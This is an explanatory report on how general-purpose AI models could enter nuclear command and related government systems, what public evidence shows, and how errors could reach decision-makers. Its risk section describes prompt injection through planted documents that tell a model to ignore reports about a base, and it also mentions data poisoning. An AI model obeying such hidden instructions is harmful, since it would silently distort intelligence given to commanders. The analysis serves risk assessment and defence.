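# AI models in nuclear command and other high-stakes government systems, and how anyone would find out

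## What is nuclear command, and how does an AI model get into a government system?

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) comprises the sensors, networks, procedures and people a state uses to detect an attack, decide whether to use nuclear weapons and send orders to its forces. General-purpose AI models are a much newer technology. The best known are large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, which can summarise a report, translate a message or write code without being built specifically for any of these tasks. Armed forces now get such models from the developer, the company that trained them, but also through contractors, cloud companies and free downloads. A developer may therefore not know which government systems use its models, and this could matter most in nuclear command.

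### The parts of nuclear command

Most public detail on NC3 is American. The Department of Defense, in *Nuclear Weapons Employment Policy, Planning and NC3*, a chapter of its 2020 handbook on nuclear matters, lists five functions. Cortino and Murphy (2026), in *The United States’ Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations*, explain what each involves:

- Situation monitoring: collecting and assessing information about friendly and hostile forces, from sensors, field commanders, classified intelligence and open sources.
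- Planning: writing and revising the plans for using nuclear weapons and other forces.
- Decision-making: the review and consultation that take place when leaders consider using or moving nuclear weapons.
- Force direction: carrying out a decision to use weapons, to stop using them or to disable them, while preventing unauthorised use.
- Force management: assigning, training, deploying and maintaining the forces from day to day.

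*U.S. Nuclear Command and Control for the 21st Century* (Harvey, 2019) describes four steps in a crisis: detecting and characterising the attack, convening the president and senior advisers, sending the authenticated order, and keeping control of the surviving forces.

The hardware used for nuclear command was built up over decades. The Congressional Research Service, in its *Defense Primer* (2026), repeats an estimate of 250 separate ground, space and airborne systems, without confirming it. They include satellites that detect the heat of a missile launch, warning radars, communications satellites hardened against attack, and command posts. The main command post is the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon. Another is in Nebraska, at the headquarters of US Strategic Command (STRATCOM), which is responsible for the nuclear forces. Specially equipped aircraft can take over if an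 attack destroys both. Many of the systems also do ordinary military work. Saltini, Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications (NC3)*, call this overlap the "entanglement problem", and it means that nobody can cleanly separate the nuclear equipment from the rest.

Only the president can order nuclear use. The Congressional Research Service treats this authority as inherent in the president's constitutional role as commander in chief. The Federation of American Scientists, in *All the King's Weapons*, traces it largely to policy tradition, which the National Security Council first codified in 1948. Either way, the president may ask for advice but needs nobody's agreement, and neither Congress nor the military can overrule the order. The president makes this decision using information that has passed through many systems and people.

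Other nuclear states organise command differently. According to Saltini and colleagues, Russia's network is similar in age and scale to the American one, while China's is simpler and has less Cold War equipment to replace. India and Pakistan each place their weapons under a collective authority led by the prime minister, with command hubs close to the political centre.

### One alert, from sensor to president

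Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer who became an analyst of nuclear command, laid out a minute-by-minute scenario of the American response to a Russian attack in *The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* (2019). His timeline is not an official schedule.

About a minute after launch, an infrared satellite detects the missile's hot plume. The data go at once to warning teams at several centres, including STRATCOM, the Pentagon and NORAD, the joint US-Canadian command that watches for air and missile attack on North America. *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16* (Hayes, 2026) examines a partially released STRATCOM instruction from 2011 that divides the teams' work into detection, discrimination and notification. Detection means picking out a launch from background noise such as the aurora or solar glare. Discrimination means judging whether the launch threatens US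 interests, using features such as its location and direction. Notification means sending the result to command centres by computer link or voice. According to the instruction, no adjustment of the system can eliminate false reports entirely. STRATCOM may have since replaced the instruction.

In Blair's timeline, the teams have to report by the fourth minute whether they have no, medium or high confidence that missiles threaten North America. If their confidence is medium or high, staff notify the president and connect whichever advisers they can reach. At around minute nine, the STRATCOM commander briefs the president on the threat, the response options and their consequences, and recommends a response. Ground radars detect the missiles in mid-flight between minutes ten and fifteen.

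That order of events fits poorly with "dual phenomenology," the safeguard that official descriptions stress most. The term means confirmation from two independent sources that work on different physical principles, usually infrared and radar. Saltini and colleagues write that the system raises an alert only after two independent sensor systems have detected the threat. The Department of Defense says only that two such sources "help clarify" the situation. If Blair is right, the radar confirmation can arrive after the president has heard the options.

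Most alerts never reach the president because the warning centres confer among themselves first. The website Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces (2023) describes three types of conference. The most common, the Missile Display Conference, took place about 1,500 to 2,000 times a year in 1979 and 1980. Threat Assessment Conferences are far rarer. Hayes reproduces figures from a 1985 thesis in which only six events reached that stage. Odom (1980), *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning*, a White House memorandum, describes one. Launches from the Kurile Islands were not unusual, but NORAD and the Pentagon's command centre convened the conference because one missile's possible path included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon.

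The officers in these conferences do not all see the same data. According to *Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces*, NORAD receives data from every warning sensor, while the other centres receive direct data from some sensors and NORAD's analysis of the rest, so their officers rely partly on NORAD's conclusions.

In Blair's timeline, if the alert is real, the president has from about minute ten to minute seventeen to deliberate. The order goes out by minute twenty, land-based missiles leave their silos from minute twenty-two, and the first Russian warheads land from minute twenty-seven. The Congressional Research Service cites analysts who think the president would have less than ten minutes to decide, and the Nuclear Threat Initiative estimates two or three at best. Missiles from submarines near the US coast might arrive in half the time. All these estimates assume the president wants to launch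 before the incoming warheads explode. The president can also wait, and some of the force, especially the submarines, would probably survive to carry out a later order.

### How a language model reaches an official

Nuclear command has used software for decades, though mostly of a different kind from general-purpose AI models. *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* (Mishra and Reiner, 2025) describes the AI in NC3 so far as narrow, meaning that each program performs one bounded task, such as recognising a launch by fixed rules. Planners have favoured deterministic programs, which always produce the same output from the same input, because engineers can verify them. A general-purpose model enters government differently. A company trains it for everyone, and the military gets access to the same product or a variant of it.

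Training starts with a network of adjustable numbers, billions or even trillions of them in a modern large language model. A computer adjusts these numbers repeatedly until the network predicts text well. The finished numbers, called parameters or weights, are stored as a set of files. Anyone with the files and enough suitable chips can run the model. Ordinary use does not change the weights, so the files contain no trace of what anyone has asked. Any record of use would be in the software around the model.

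The host is the party that runs the model on its computers. An integrator, a contractor that builds the model into a product, usually sits between the host and the official. The integrator writes standing instructions that accompany every request, connects the model to the customer's documents, controls who may log in, and gives the product a name and a user interface. Any product, workflow or system that relies on someone else's model is a downstream application.

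Suppose an officer at a regional headquarters clicks "summarise overnight reporting" in a contractor's planning program. The program fetches forty reports, adds its standing instructions and sends everything to the host as a single request. The host's machines return a page of text, and the program puts it into a briefing template. The name of the company that trained the model may not appear on the screen. Next month the contractor may switch to another company's model without changing how the button looks.

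Forms of supply differ mainly in who hosts the model, and so in how far removed it is from its developer.

The shortest route into a government system is the developer's own API, an interface through which another company's software sends requests to a model and receives its answers. The developer hosts the model, and the customer accepts a usage policy, the contractual rules on how it may use the model. Even on this route, the customer may be an integrator with its own customers.

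On a commercial cloud, a company such as Amazon, Microsoft or Google runs the model in its data centres by agreement with the developer. The contractor or agency has an account with the cloud company and sends its requests there. The developer's usage policy can still bind the contractor or agency through the cloud company's terms.

A government cloud is a separate set of data centres that cloud companies run for public agencies, with stricter rules about who may work on the machines and what information the machines may hold. For the integrator, moving from the commercial version can involve as much work on security approvals as on new engineering.

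Highly classified work is usually done on air-gapped systems, which have no connection to the public internet. Some government clouds for classified work are also air-gapped. Staff bring the model's weights in on physical media or through a controlled transfer, and they bring in every update the same way. Once the weights are inside, the model can answer requests without sending anything to the company that made it.

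Developers are furthest removed from users when a model is open-weight. The developer publishes the files, and anyone can download them, train them further, rename the result and run it on private machines. A licence may set conditions, but people can use the model without opening an account with the developer, paying it or sending it requests.

A contractor can also combine these routes, for example by building and testing a product on a commercial cloud, then delivering the classified version with an open-weight model inside. How much the model's developer can observe depends on the route and the contracts involved.

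### Three meanings of "connected to nuclear command"

People who argue about AI in nuclear command often mean different things by it. The most extreme possibility is a model that can release or transmit a launch order. Blair describes the order as about half the length of a tweet, containing the time of launch, the chosen option, unlock codes and authentication codes. Saltini and colleagues list ordinary, pre-programmed systems that already help by composing the authenticated message once a human has decided. A language model would add very little to such a short, rigid task. Installing one would also mean changing some of the most sensitive equipment a state owns, and the engineers who maintain and test that equipment would probably notice, even if the public heard nothing.

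A model can also be connected to advise people in the chain. Software that does this is usually called decision support. It gathers, ranks or summarises information, or proposes options, for a person who decides. Command centres such as those of STRATCOM and NORAD already have programs that present options and consequences quickly, according to Saltini and colleagues. A language model in that role might draft the commander's briefing or answer questions about a war plan. The programme could well be secret, but its users would know that they had a new tool.

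The standard reassurance in both cases is that there is a human in the loop, meaning that a named action cannot happen until a person approves it. In the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, quoted in the *Defense Primer*, the US government promised to keep a human in the loop for every action "critical to informing and executing" a presidential decision to begin or end nuclear use. The word "informing" extends the promise well beyond the launch itself, but the quoted wording doesn't specify which actions are critical. An approval is also only as good as what the person is able to check. In the regional warning system, for example, Hayes writes that an operator in peacetime must take two separate actions, such as pressing a button twice, to send out a missile report. In a crisis, the site commander may reduce this to one. The second press guards against sending a report by accident, but it doesn't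 test the software that produced the report.

The remaining possibility, and the hardest to notice, is a model that shapes information before it enters the chain. The STRATCOM instruction defines strategic warning as notice that hostilities may be imminent, perhaps days ahead or longer, and adds that intelligence sources would probably provide it. The Pentagon's warning process also combines sensor data with intelligence. Someone has to translate the intercepts, condense the reports and choose which of them to send upward. A model that helps with this work in an intelligence office has no link to any nuclear system, and the office may have bought it for general paperwork. Analysts pass on its output under their own names. Hayes describes boards that control changes to the warning architecture, but they would presumably never review an office's choice of summarising software. Humans can therefore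 make every later approval, as promised, without anyone learning that a model selected the facts they were given.

A false alarm in 1980 shows how far people will go on the basis of processed information. According to a record at the National Security Archive, displays at the Pentagon showed 220 intercontinental missiles that had supposedly already struck. The duty officer had convened a Missile Display Conference, which then became a Threat Assessment Conference, and Pacific Command launched its airborne command post in response. NORAD ended the scare by checking the warning sensors, which had reported nothing. The alarm involved no language model, and the fault was in displays rather than intelligence reporting. But the officers could quickly compare the screen with raw data, whereas checking a summary of three hundred reports for a missing fact requires somebody to read all of them.

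This meaning of "connected" is arguably too broad, since it would also make a search engine or a spellchecker part of nuclear command. A workable limit is to count a model only if its output feeds one of the five functions and nobody later in the process routinely checks that output against the original material.

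## Is AI already part of nuclear command?

American nuclear command has relied on automated software since the 1950s, and the Space Force has paid for at least one machine-learning program for its missile-warning satellites. Whether a general-purpose model works anywhere inside the system is much less clear. Commanders have said that they want AI there and are developing tools, but they have not said that any of these tools contains a language model. The public evidence varies a great deal in strength:

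- Confirmed by officials: STRATCOM intends to use AI to speed up human decisions, and in 2024 it was developing decision-support tools for that purpose.
- Planned or funded: a program that filters out false missile tracks, and a system that would combine sensor data with classified intelligence.
- Inferred by analysts: advanced commercial models are probably already entering parts of the nuclear enterprise, meaning the weapons, laboratories, forces and command systems taken together.
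- Unknown outside government: what software runs on the classified networks, and which companies' models, if any, are inside it.

### Older automation and newer AI

The United States first used computers in nuclear command to detect bombers. *On the Precipice* (Hays, 2026) traces American NC3 back to the Semi-Automatic Ground Environment, an air defence network begun in the early 1950s, and to the Ballistic Missile Early Warning System, designed a few years later. (Peter Hays is not the Hayes who examined STRATCOM's warning instruction.) Software still does much of the routine work. According to Saltini and colleagues, the Integrated Tactical Warning/Attack Assessment system combines raw sensor feeds and characterises possible threats automatically. Other programs track the readiness of the nuclear forces, so nobody has to poll each unit.

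The Soviet Union went further with Perimeter, also known as Dead Hand. After the Cold War, former Soviet officers described it as insurance against a first strike that killed the country's leaders. The leadership could switch it on in a crisis. If sensors then detected signs of nuclear explosions and the system could no longer reach the General Staff, a small crew in a bunker could launch rockets that broadcast the firing order to the surviving missiles. Pranay Vaddi, a former senior director for arms control at the US National Security Council, cites Perimeter in ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI* to argue that the debate over AI and nuclear weapons is an old one, although a system like this needs only fixed rules and 1980s hardware.

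People use "AI" for several kinds of software. In a rule-based program, engineers write the rule, for example to raise an alert when a heat signature passes some threshold. A narrow machine-learning program derives a rule for a single task from thousands of past examples, and typically returns a label or a score. Neither can handle as wide a range of tasks as a language model. Officials who talk about nuclear command tend to say only "AI" or "AI/ML" (artificial intelligence and machine learning), so it is unclear which kind of software they are buying.

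### Warning

The public record is most complete for early warning. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes the existing systems as semi-automated, meaning that they detect and track possible launches and human operators interpret the result. *Inaugural "Fight Tonight" Winning Innovation Project Currently in Software Development* (Sodders, 2023) reports that Space Force personnel track more than 6,500 potential missile events a month, with about 1,200 false alarms for every real event, which implies five or six real events a month.

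In 2022 a Space Force team led by Anita McCorvey won an internal competition with a plan to reduce the number of false tracks. Its program would learn from operational logs to classify each track as real or false, using dozens of features such as motion, speed and altitude. The team received $3 million towards a total budget of $5.4 million. According to Space Force, in a trial on more than 100,000 tracks the method removed 80 per cent of the false ones without discarding a single real event.

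Even then, operators would see about 240 false alarms for each real event. The claim that no real event was lost is harder to judge, because Sodders does not say how many of the tracks were real. If the sample had the same mix as the monthly traffic, it held only about 80 real tracks. A program that misses none of 80 could still, by the usual statistical standard, have a true miss rate of 3 or 4 per cent. The team may well have used a sample with more real launches.

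Northrop Grumman developed the software for the Space Based Infrared System, a set of missile-warning satellites. Reim wrote in *New Northrop Algorithms To Reduce SBIRS False Missile Tracks By 80%* that it was due to start operational use in the ground stations in 2025. Both articles describe a schedule, so they are good evidence that the software was funded but not that it entered service. If it did enter service, machine learning now helps to decide which possible launches an American warning officer sees. The software does only one narrow job, however, and is very different from a chatbot.

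The Pentagon's newer plans are much broader. In *Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine* (2026), the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that brings in commercial technology, solicits software that combines live video, satellite imagery, radar data and classified intelligence reports into one picture of space and missile threats. Results should appear within five seconds of the data arriving, and preferably within two. Alerts would carry a confidence score and could feed "analyst-in-the-loop, human-on-the-loop, or automated workflows". A human on the loop supervises and can step in, but the process does not wait for approval. The suggested techniques include computer vision and knowledge graphs, which store facts as linked items. They do not include language models, though one would be an obvious choice for reading the intelligence reports.

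Companies had until 24 September 2026 to respond, so the Pentagon is still seeking the system. Military Times' *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (2026) describes it as a way to help missile defence operators decide quickly how to use scarce interceptors. That work is mostly conventional, but missile defence shares many sensors with nuclear warning, and the Pentagon also wants direct machine-to-machine links to "automated command-and-control" software. In a further step in the same direction, Space Systems Command, the Space Force's procurement arm, signed 20 agreements with twelve companies in late 2025 and early 2026 to develop interceptors in orbit, and it says AI must be part of such defences.

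Agahi lists other possible uses of AI in warning. A program could compare the infrared signature of a suspected launch with those of known missiles, or detect sensor readings that suggest a malfunction. Detecting malfunctions would address a weakness, since technical faults have caused several false alarms. Neither use would show why another country had launched a missile, because that depends on political and military context that the sensors do not record.

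### Planning and targeting

General Anthony Cotton, who took over STRATCOM in December 2022, gave the plainest official confirmation in an October 2024 speech. TWZ's *How The Military Wants AI To Help Control America’s Nuclear Arsenal* (2025) quotes him as saying that his command was developing "AI-enabled human-led decision support tools" for complex situations with little time. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AI ‘Will Enhance’ Nuclear Command and Control, Says STRATCOM Boss* (2024) reports his condition that AI must never make the decisions itself. He was also worried about AI influencing decisions less visibly, and in the same speech he called for research into "indirect integration of AI into nuclear decision-making".

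A month later Cotton said he wanted the tools to help STRATCOM answer faster when a president asks how the military could carry out some course of action. Working out options might take a couple of hours, and he would prefer a couple of minutes. He also wanted to process intelligence and surveillance products faster and get a better view of the status of his own forces. He denied that STRATCOM had, or would ever have, anything like WOPR, the computer that nearly starts a nuclear war in the 1983 film *WarGames*.

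Cotton's remarks could equally describe a chatbot that answers questions about war plans or a dashboard that uses ordinary statistics to show which bombers are ready, and he did not say which he meant. His written statement to the Senate in March 2025, which Hays quotes, is no more specific about the technology, but it gives some idea of timing. Cotton wrote that STRATCOM "will use" AI and machine learning to speed up human decisions, and that it needs data scientists to do so. He also saw opportunities to "bridge the gap toward adopting AI/ML into the nuclear systems architecture", so adoption in the core systems had probably not gone very far.

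The evidence for AI in targeting is thinner. Older planning software calculates trajectories and works from fixed flight profiles and logistics. Saltini and colleagues expect a shift to AI tools that continuously generate strike options and re-rank them as new intelligence arrives. They draw partly on the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, which lists "adaptive nuclear planning" among the functions of NC3. The phrase is compatible with their reading, but the word "adaptive" alone is not evidence of an AI programme, because planners can also adapt a plan with faster software of the old kind.

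### Communications

A launch order has to get through even if an attack has destroyed part of the network, so it can travel by several routes. For example, very-low-frequency transmitters at about ten fixed sites broadcast to submerged submarines, and Navy E-6B aircraft can relay messages if the ground stations are gone.

Major General Ty Neuman, the director of plans and requirements at Air Force Global Strike Command, wants AI to choose the fastest and most secure of such routes. At a 2025 symposium that TWZ attended, he argued that signals would be going in a hundred directions and that no human operator could tell which paths an enemy had compromised. He also insisted on a human in the loop to check that the transmitted data are correct. A person can check the content of a short message but, by Neuman's own account, could not judge the route, so human approval of the routing would be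 close to a formality.

Neuman was describing something he envisioned, and he named no programme. Saltini and colleagues suggest one candidate, the Network Tactical Common Data Link, which the Navy is developing to share intelligence and command information among ships, aircraft and unmanned vehicles. They think the next version will probably include AI, based on the system's technical specifications and STRATCOM's general priorities, but acknowledge that the contractor, BAE Systems, does not mention AI. Even if they are right, the AI need not be a general-purpose model. Finding a path through a damaged network is a narrow problem with a measurable answer, and a language model has no obvious advantage at it.

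### Cybersecurity and maintenance

In a 2026 interview with War on the Rocks, Paul Scharre and Michael Depp, who analysed AI and nuclear stability in a 2024 article, named NC3 cybersecurity as an example of continuing progress. AI security software usually learns a network's normal traffic and flags departures from it. Colonel Ryan Rose of Space Systems Command, who spoke at the same symposium as Neuman, said that AI could also analyse cybersecurity trends and show what adversaries are doing. A general-purpose model is more plausible here than in message routing, because companies already use language models to review code and read security logs. However, neither the interview nor Rose's remarks identify the kind of AI involved.

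Rose also said the tools could use historical data in NC3 to predict when equipment will need maintenance, plan upgrades and reduce the risk of unexpected interruptions. Elsewhere in the Department of Defense, according to TWZ, AI already assists with maintenance and logistics. This is probably one of the easier uses for officials to approve, since a mechanic can inspect a part that the software flags as about to fail, which isn't possible with an adversary's intentions.

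### How far has integration gone?

Analysts read this record very differently. Jack Shanahan, a retired lieutenant general who directed the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, wrote in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (Arms Control Association, 2025) that there was no evidence that any nuclear state intended to integrate AI directly into its NC3 systems or formal decision procedures. But six months earlier, Cotton had told the Senate about adopting AI in the "nuclear systems architecture", in testimony that Shanahan himself quotes. The two statements are compatible only if "directly" has a narrow meaning, such as giving a machine part of the decision itself.

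Shanahan is more concerned about systems outside NC3. He calls indirect integration, through "nuclear-adjacent" systems, "all but certain". He thinks language models used outside NC3 may pose a more immediate risk than their distance from the weapons suggests, partly because people who read the assessments these models shape may not be told that AI was involved.

In June 2026 Scharre and Depp told War on the Rocks that nuclear operations were "clearly taking a back seat" in the Pentagon's work on AI, which was concentrating on planning, intelligence analysis, operations and back-office work. Three months later, Isabelle Williams argued in the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (2026) that integration was already underway in intelligence analysis, cyber operations, targeting, decision support and the wider information environment.

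The lists overlap heavily. Scharre and Depp treat intelligence analysis and planning as things the Pentagon is doing instead of nuclear AI, while Williams counts intelligence analysis and decision support as AI moving into the nuclear enterprise. They could agree on who uses AI for what and still disagree about whether integration has happened. Williams has good reason to draw the boundary widely, but doing so makes it easy to call integration "underway". The narrower claim, that a model's output now reaches warning officers or STRATCOM's planners, would require evidence about a particular system, but Williams lists only general categories of use.

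Saltini and colleagues go further. They think it "highly likely" that the integration of cutting-edge AI is already underway, citing two AI companies' work with the nuclear weapons establishment. OpenAI agreed to let cleared researchers at the Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia laboratories use its reasoning models. Anthropic worked with the National Nuclear Security Administration, which oversees those laboratories, to evaluate what its Claude model could do in the nuclear domain. These arrangements show that the companies and the agency have working relationships and people with clearances. However, the laboratories design and maintain warheads; they do not run the warning network or send launch orders. Evaluating what a model knows about nuclear weapons is even further from installing it in a command centre.

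Robert Peters of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, argues for using language models more deliberately. In *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons* (2026), he proposes that the Pentagon use them to study how an adversary might respond to American strikes. In his example, a model has information about Chinese leaders, aims and forces, and planners ask it how China might respond to a conventional strike on a naval base on Hainan. It might return a 68 per cent chance of large conventional attacks on US bases in Guam and Japan, a 20 per cent chance of no response, a 10 per cent chance of a nuclear strike on the base in Guam, and a 2 per cent chance of one on Hawaii. Commanders would treat the answer as one input among several. Peters insists that humans must keep the decision to use nuclear weapons, and he quotes Shanahan's warning against reducing their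 involvement.

Peters argues that if models predict an adversary better than people do, it is irresponsible not to use them. Whether they do is hard to test. Weather forecasters can check whether it rained on 68 per cent of the days they gave a 68 per cent chance of rain, but there is no comparable series of wars between nuclear powers to test a model against. Researchers could test it on conventional crises, though success there might not carry over. Peters's proposal is also broader than his title implies. He suggests that a commander under presidential orders to carry out a nuclear strike could ask the model which option would be most likely to end the war. That would make a language model part of nuclear planning, even if a human made every choice.

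### Other nuclear states

American commanders testify in public and American agencies publish solicitations. Other nuclear states disclose less, but that is not evidence that they are restrained in using AI.

Russia inherited Perimeter. According to the summary of ChinaTalk's interview, Russia needs an automated nuclear chain of command and the United States does not. A state that fears losing its leaders in a surprise attack would presumably gain more from a system that can outlast them. It is an open question whether Russia has added machine learning to Perimeter or to its warning network.

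Saltini and colleagues think that China can install modern technology quickly because it lacks Cold War equipment. Their argument is about what China could do and isn't based on any particular system. In November 2024, China and the United States agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, but this doesn't rule out using AI in warning and planning.

Britain and France joined the United States in a 2022 working paper for the United Nations that made much the same promise of human control as that year's American posture review. The paper never mentions AI, as Shanahan points out, so it reveals nothing about the software in British or French systems.

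Saltini and colleagues worry that centralised command with little infrastructure creates single points of failure in India and Pakistan. This arrangement could also make one AI tool more influential than it would be in a larger network, though that is a guess based on the structure. According to The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine*, officials of the American firm Rhombus Power say its software helped calm a flare-up between the two countries by identifying activity at Pakistani bases that people could have mistaken for nuclear escalation. If the claim is true, AI has already influenced a judgement about nuclear weapons without being part of either country's command system.

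### Conventional systems that feed nuclear decisions

Nuclear and conventional systems are entangled, so it is hard to use AI in one without bringing it closer to the other. The F-15E, for instance, is a conventional strike aircraft that can also carry nuclear bombs. If the Air Force used AI to predict when its F-15Es needed repairs, the tool would also affect how many nuclear-capable aircraft were ready to fly. Shanahan notes that the US Air Force alone owns more than 100 NC3 systems, and that a "staggering" number of other networks, sensors and platforms feed into the nuclear enterprise or could do so. He thinks the line between nuclear and conventional systems is even less distinct in some other nuclear states.

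The military is also adopting AI fastest on the conventional side. *Pentagon Reveals New AI ‘Acceleration’ Strategy* (Machi, 2026) reports that the strategy the Pentagon adopted in January 2026 calls for AI across all military functions. A month earlier, the Pentagon had introduced GenAI.mil, a platform that offers AI tools to its employees. Employees who write assessments could use the same general tools as those who write travel requests. *Как фалшивите видеоклипове могат да доведат до края на света?* (Dnes.bg), a Bulgarian summary of an essay by Erin Dumbacher, mentions the platform. Dumbacher argues that humans must stay in control of nuclear early warning as long as language models still invent facts.

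AI in targeting has a longer history. Project Maven, which the Pentagon established in 2017, began with image recognition software, a narrow form of machine learning, that searches drone and satellite footage for objects of interest. Military leaders say it has greatly reduced the time needed to find and strike targets, but the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, cautions that many claims about the effectiveness of military AI are untested.

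The evidence for language models is more recent. Agahi writes that the US military used AI to analyse intelligence and identify potential targets during the 2026 war against Iran, and that this considerably shortened the targeting process. He cites a March 2026 *Washington Post* report on the role of AI from Anthropic, which makes the Claude language models. Scharre and Depp call intelligence analysis and planning for Iran the most notable recent military use of AI. In these accounts, the technology is much closer to decisions about force than in any public account of NC3.

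Agahi connects this use with the strike on an elementary school in Minab on 28 February, which killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. She presents it as a warning about relying on AI-generated assessments without checking the intelligence behind them. The military's use of AI in the campaign does not by itself prove that a model selected the school, or that people working without one would have noticed the error.

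Intelligence from conventional work also reaches nuclear commanders through normal channels. STRATCOM relies on data that the Defense Intelligence Agency collects, according to *Stratcom Commander*, GovCIO Media & Research's report on a speech by Cotton's successor, Admiral Richard Correll. This data flow is a concrete channel for the indirect integration that Shanahan expects.

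## What could go wrong if a general-purpose model is in the chain?

The most serious failures would probably begin well before anyone discusses a launch, in the intelligence work that reaches nuclear commanders indirectly.

### How an error reaches a decision-maker

A language model writes by repeatedly choosing a likely next word. Nothing in that process checks the text against the facts, so the model can invent a detail (a "hallucination") or omit an important one. In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) name both faults as risks for national security users. They do not say how often either occurs, and a rate measured on news articles might not hold for intercepted messages.

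Suppose forty reports arrive overnight. Several describe missile units leaving their bases, and one mentions that the government announced an exercise two weeks ago. The model's summary covers the movements but omits the exercise. An analyst checks each sentence against its source and finds no mistake. The next office combines the summary with others and calls the movements a "dispersal". By the time a commander reads the assessment, the report of the exercise, which might explain the movements, is three documents back. An invented report would have been easier to catch, because anyone who looked for its source would have found none. Shanahan expects such errors to grow when several AI systems use one another's output, since a small mistake in one can have a disproportionate effect on later assessments.

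A careful reader could still notice that something is missing, but people tend to rely on machines more than they should, a habit psychologists call automation bias. A tool works well for months, its users check it less and less, and then it fails on an unusual case that nobody examines. More reliable tools can make this worse. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a review which found that people made more of these errors with software that was always highly accurate than with software whose accuracy varied. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment with 2,784 participants, who were less likely to correct an AI system's wrong suggestions when doing so took extra work, as rereading forty reports would.

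Military training may reduce automation bias. Kahn and colleagues gave 236 US Army cadets at West Point a target identification task, offered them advice from either an algorithm or a human analyst, and let them change their answers. The cadets showed less automation bias than 702 members of the public in nine countries. However, they had formed their own view of the target before the advice arrived, whereas someone who reads a summary has no earlier view to compare it with. The cadets were also answering a survey and were in no danger.

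Too much distrust of a system can be just as deadly. In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification.

An adversary could also cause an error on purpose. It would have to guess which sources an intelligence office collects, such as local news sites, and plant material there. The office's software would then collect the material and pass it to the model. A language model receives its instructions and its documents as one stream of text, so a sentence hidden in a document can sometimes act as a command, for example to ignore reports about a certain base. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025), a report on a workshop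 of 30 specialists, also describes data poisoning, in which an attacker alters the data that a model learns from. Shanahan also mentions faked recordings of leaders and disinformation designed to set off the indicators that warning analysts watch.

Vaddi told ChinaTalk that scholars may have focused a little too much on cyber vulnerabilities, given how slowly AI is entering nuclear decision support. In the same interview, Chris McGuire, a former State Department specialist in nuclear arms control, pointed out that AI can also expose fakes. That is a fair answer for a faked speech, which thousands of people would examine, but it is less convincing for an instruction hidden in a document that perhaps no person ever reads.

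Finally, the host can replace a model without changing the rest of the system. Suppose a contractor wrote its instructions for a version that always listed reports contradicting the main conclusion. The new version does better on general tests but writes shorter summaries that omit those reports. The contractor sees no error message, and nobody repeats the acceptance tests. On an air-gapped network, an old version is more likely to stay in place for years and become outdated. There is no publicly known case of either failure in a nuclear system.

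### Illustration: two alarms that share one model

Safeguards such as dual phenomenology assume that separate sources make mistakes independently. Suppose one office reads satellite reports, another reads intercepted messages, and both use products that contain the same model. If the model misreads the same technical term in both sets of documents, a commander receives matching assessments from both offices and takes the match as confirmation.

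As a made-up example, suppose that one in 10,000 alerts is a real attack, and that each source detects 99 per cent of real attacks but also wrongly reports an attack for 1 per cent of harmless alerts. Out of 10,000 alerts, one source will raise about 100 false alarms and one true alarm, so an alarm from a single source means only about a 1 per cent chance of attack.

Each independent alarm multiplies the odds by 99, which is 0.99 divided by 0.01, so two alarms bring them to 9,801 to 9,999, or about 50 per cent. The second source is valuable because it repeats only about one of the first source's hundred false alarms. If both sources pass through one model and share all its errors, the second repeats all hundred. The true probability then stays near 1 per cent, but a commander who believes the sources are independent will think it is about 50 per cent.

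| Evidence | True alarms per 10,000 alerts | False alarms per 10,000 alerts | Chance of a real attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| One alarm | 1 | 100 | 1% |
| Two alarms, independent errors | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| Two alarms, second source repeats 10% of the first's false alarms | 1 | 10 | 9% |
| Two alarms, second source repeats half of them | 1 | 50 | 2% |
| Two alarms, fully shared errors | 1 | 100 | 1% |

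Even a small overlap in the errors of two alarms removes most of the benefit of having the second. In a crisis, officers would reasonably start from higher odds of an attack, but shared errors would still be a problem. At prior odds of 1 to 99, for example, if one alarm raises the probability of an attack to 50 per cent, a second alarm with independent errors raises it to 99 per cent, while a second alarm with fully shared errors leaves it at 50.

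Buying models from different developers would not guarantee that their errors were independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time, against 33 per cent if they had picked wrong answers at random. The more accurate models made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. One pair, from Google and the software company Writer, matched on 99.87 per cent of the questions both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public link between them.

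*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports a similar result for forecasts, which are closer to intelligence work. On 568 questions about future events, the errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82. Some correlation is unavoidable, because a surprising event makes every sensible forecaster wrong in the same direction. Errors on exam questions also overlap partly because some wrong answers tempt everyone. These results therefore can't supply the overlap figure in the table, but they are good reason not to assume it is zero. They are also a reason against using a second model to check the first. Kim and colleagues found that a model judging weaker models gave them too much credit, because it marked answers as correct when it would have made the same mistake.

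### What people did in 1960, 1979 and 1983

On 5 October 1960, a new warning radar at Thule in Greenland reported a large missile attack. Officers at NORAD doubted it, partly because Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev was at the United Nations in New York. No missiles arrived, and engineers traced the signals to echoes from the rising moon.

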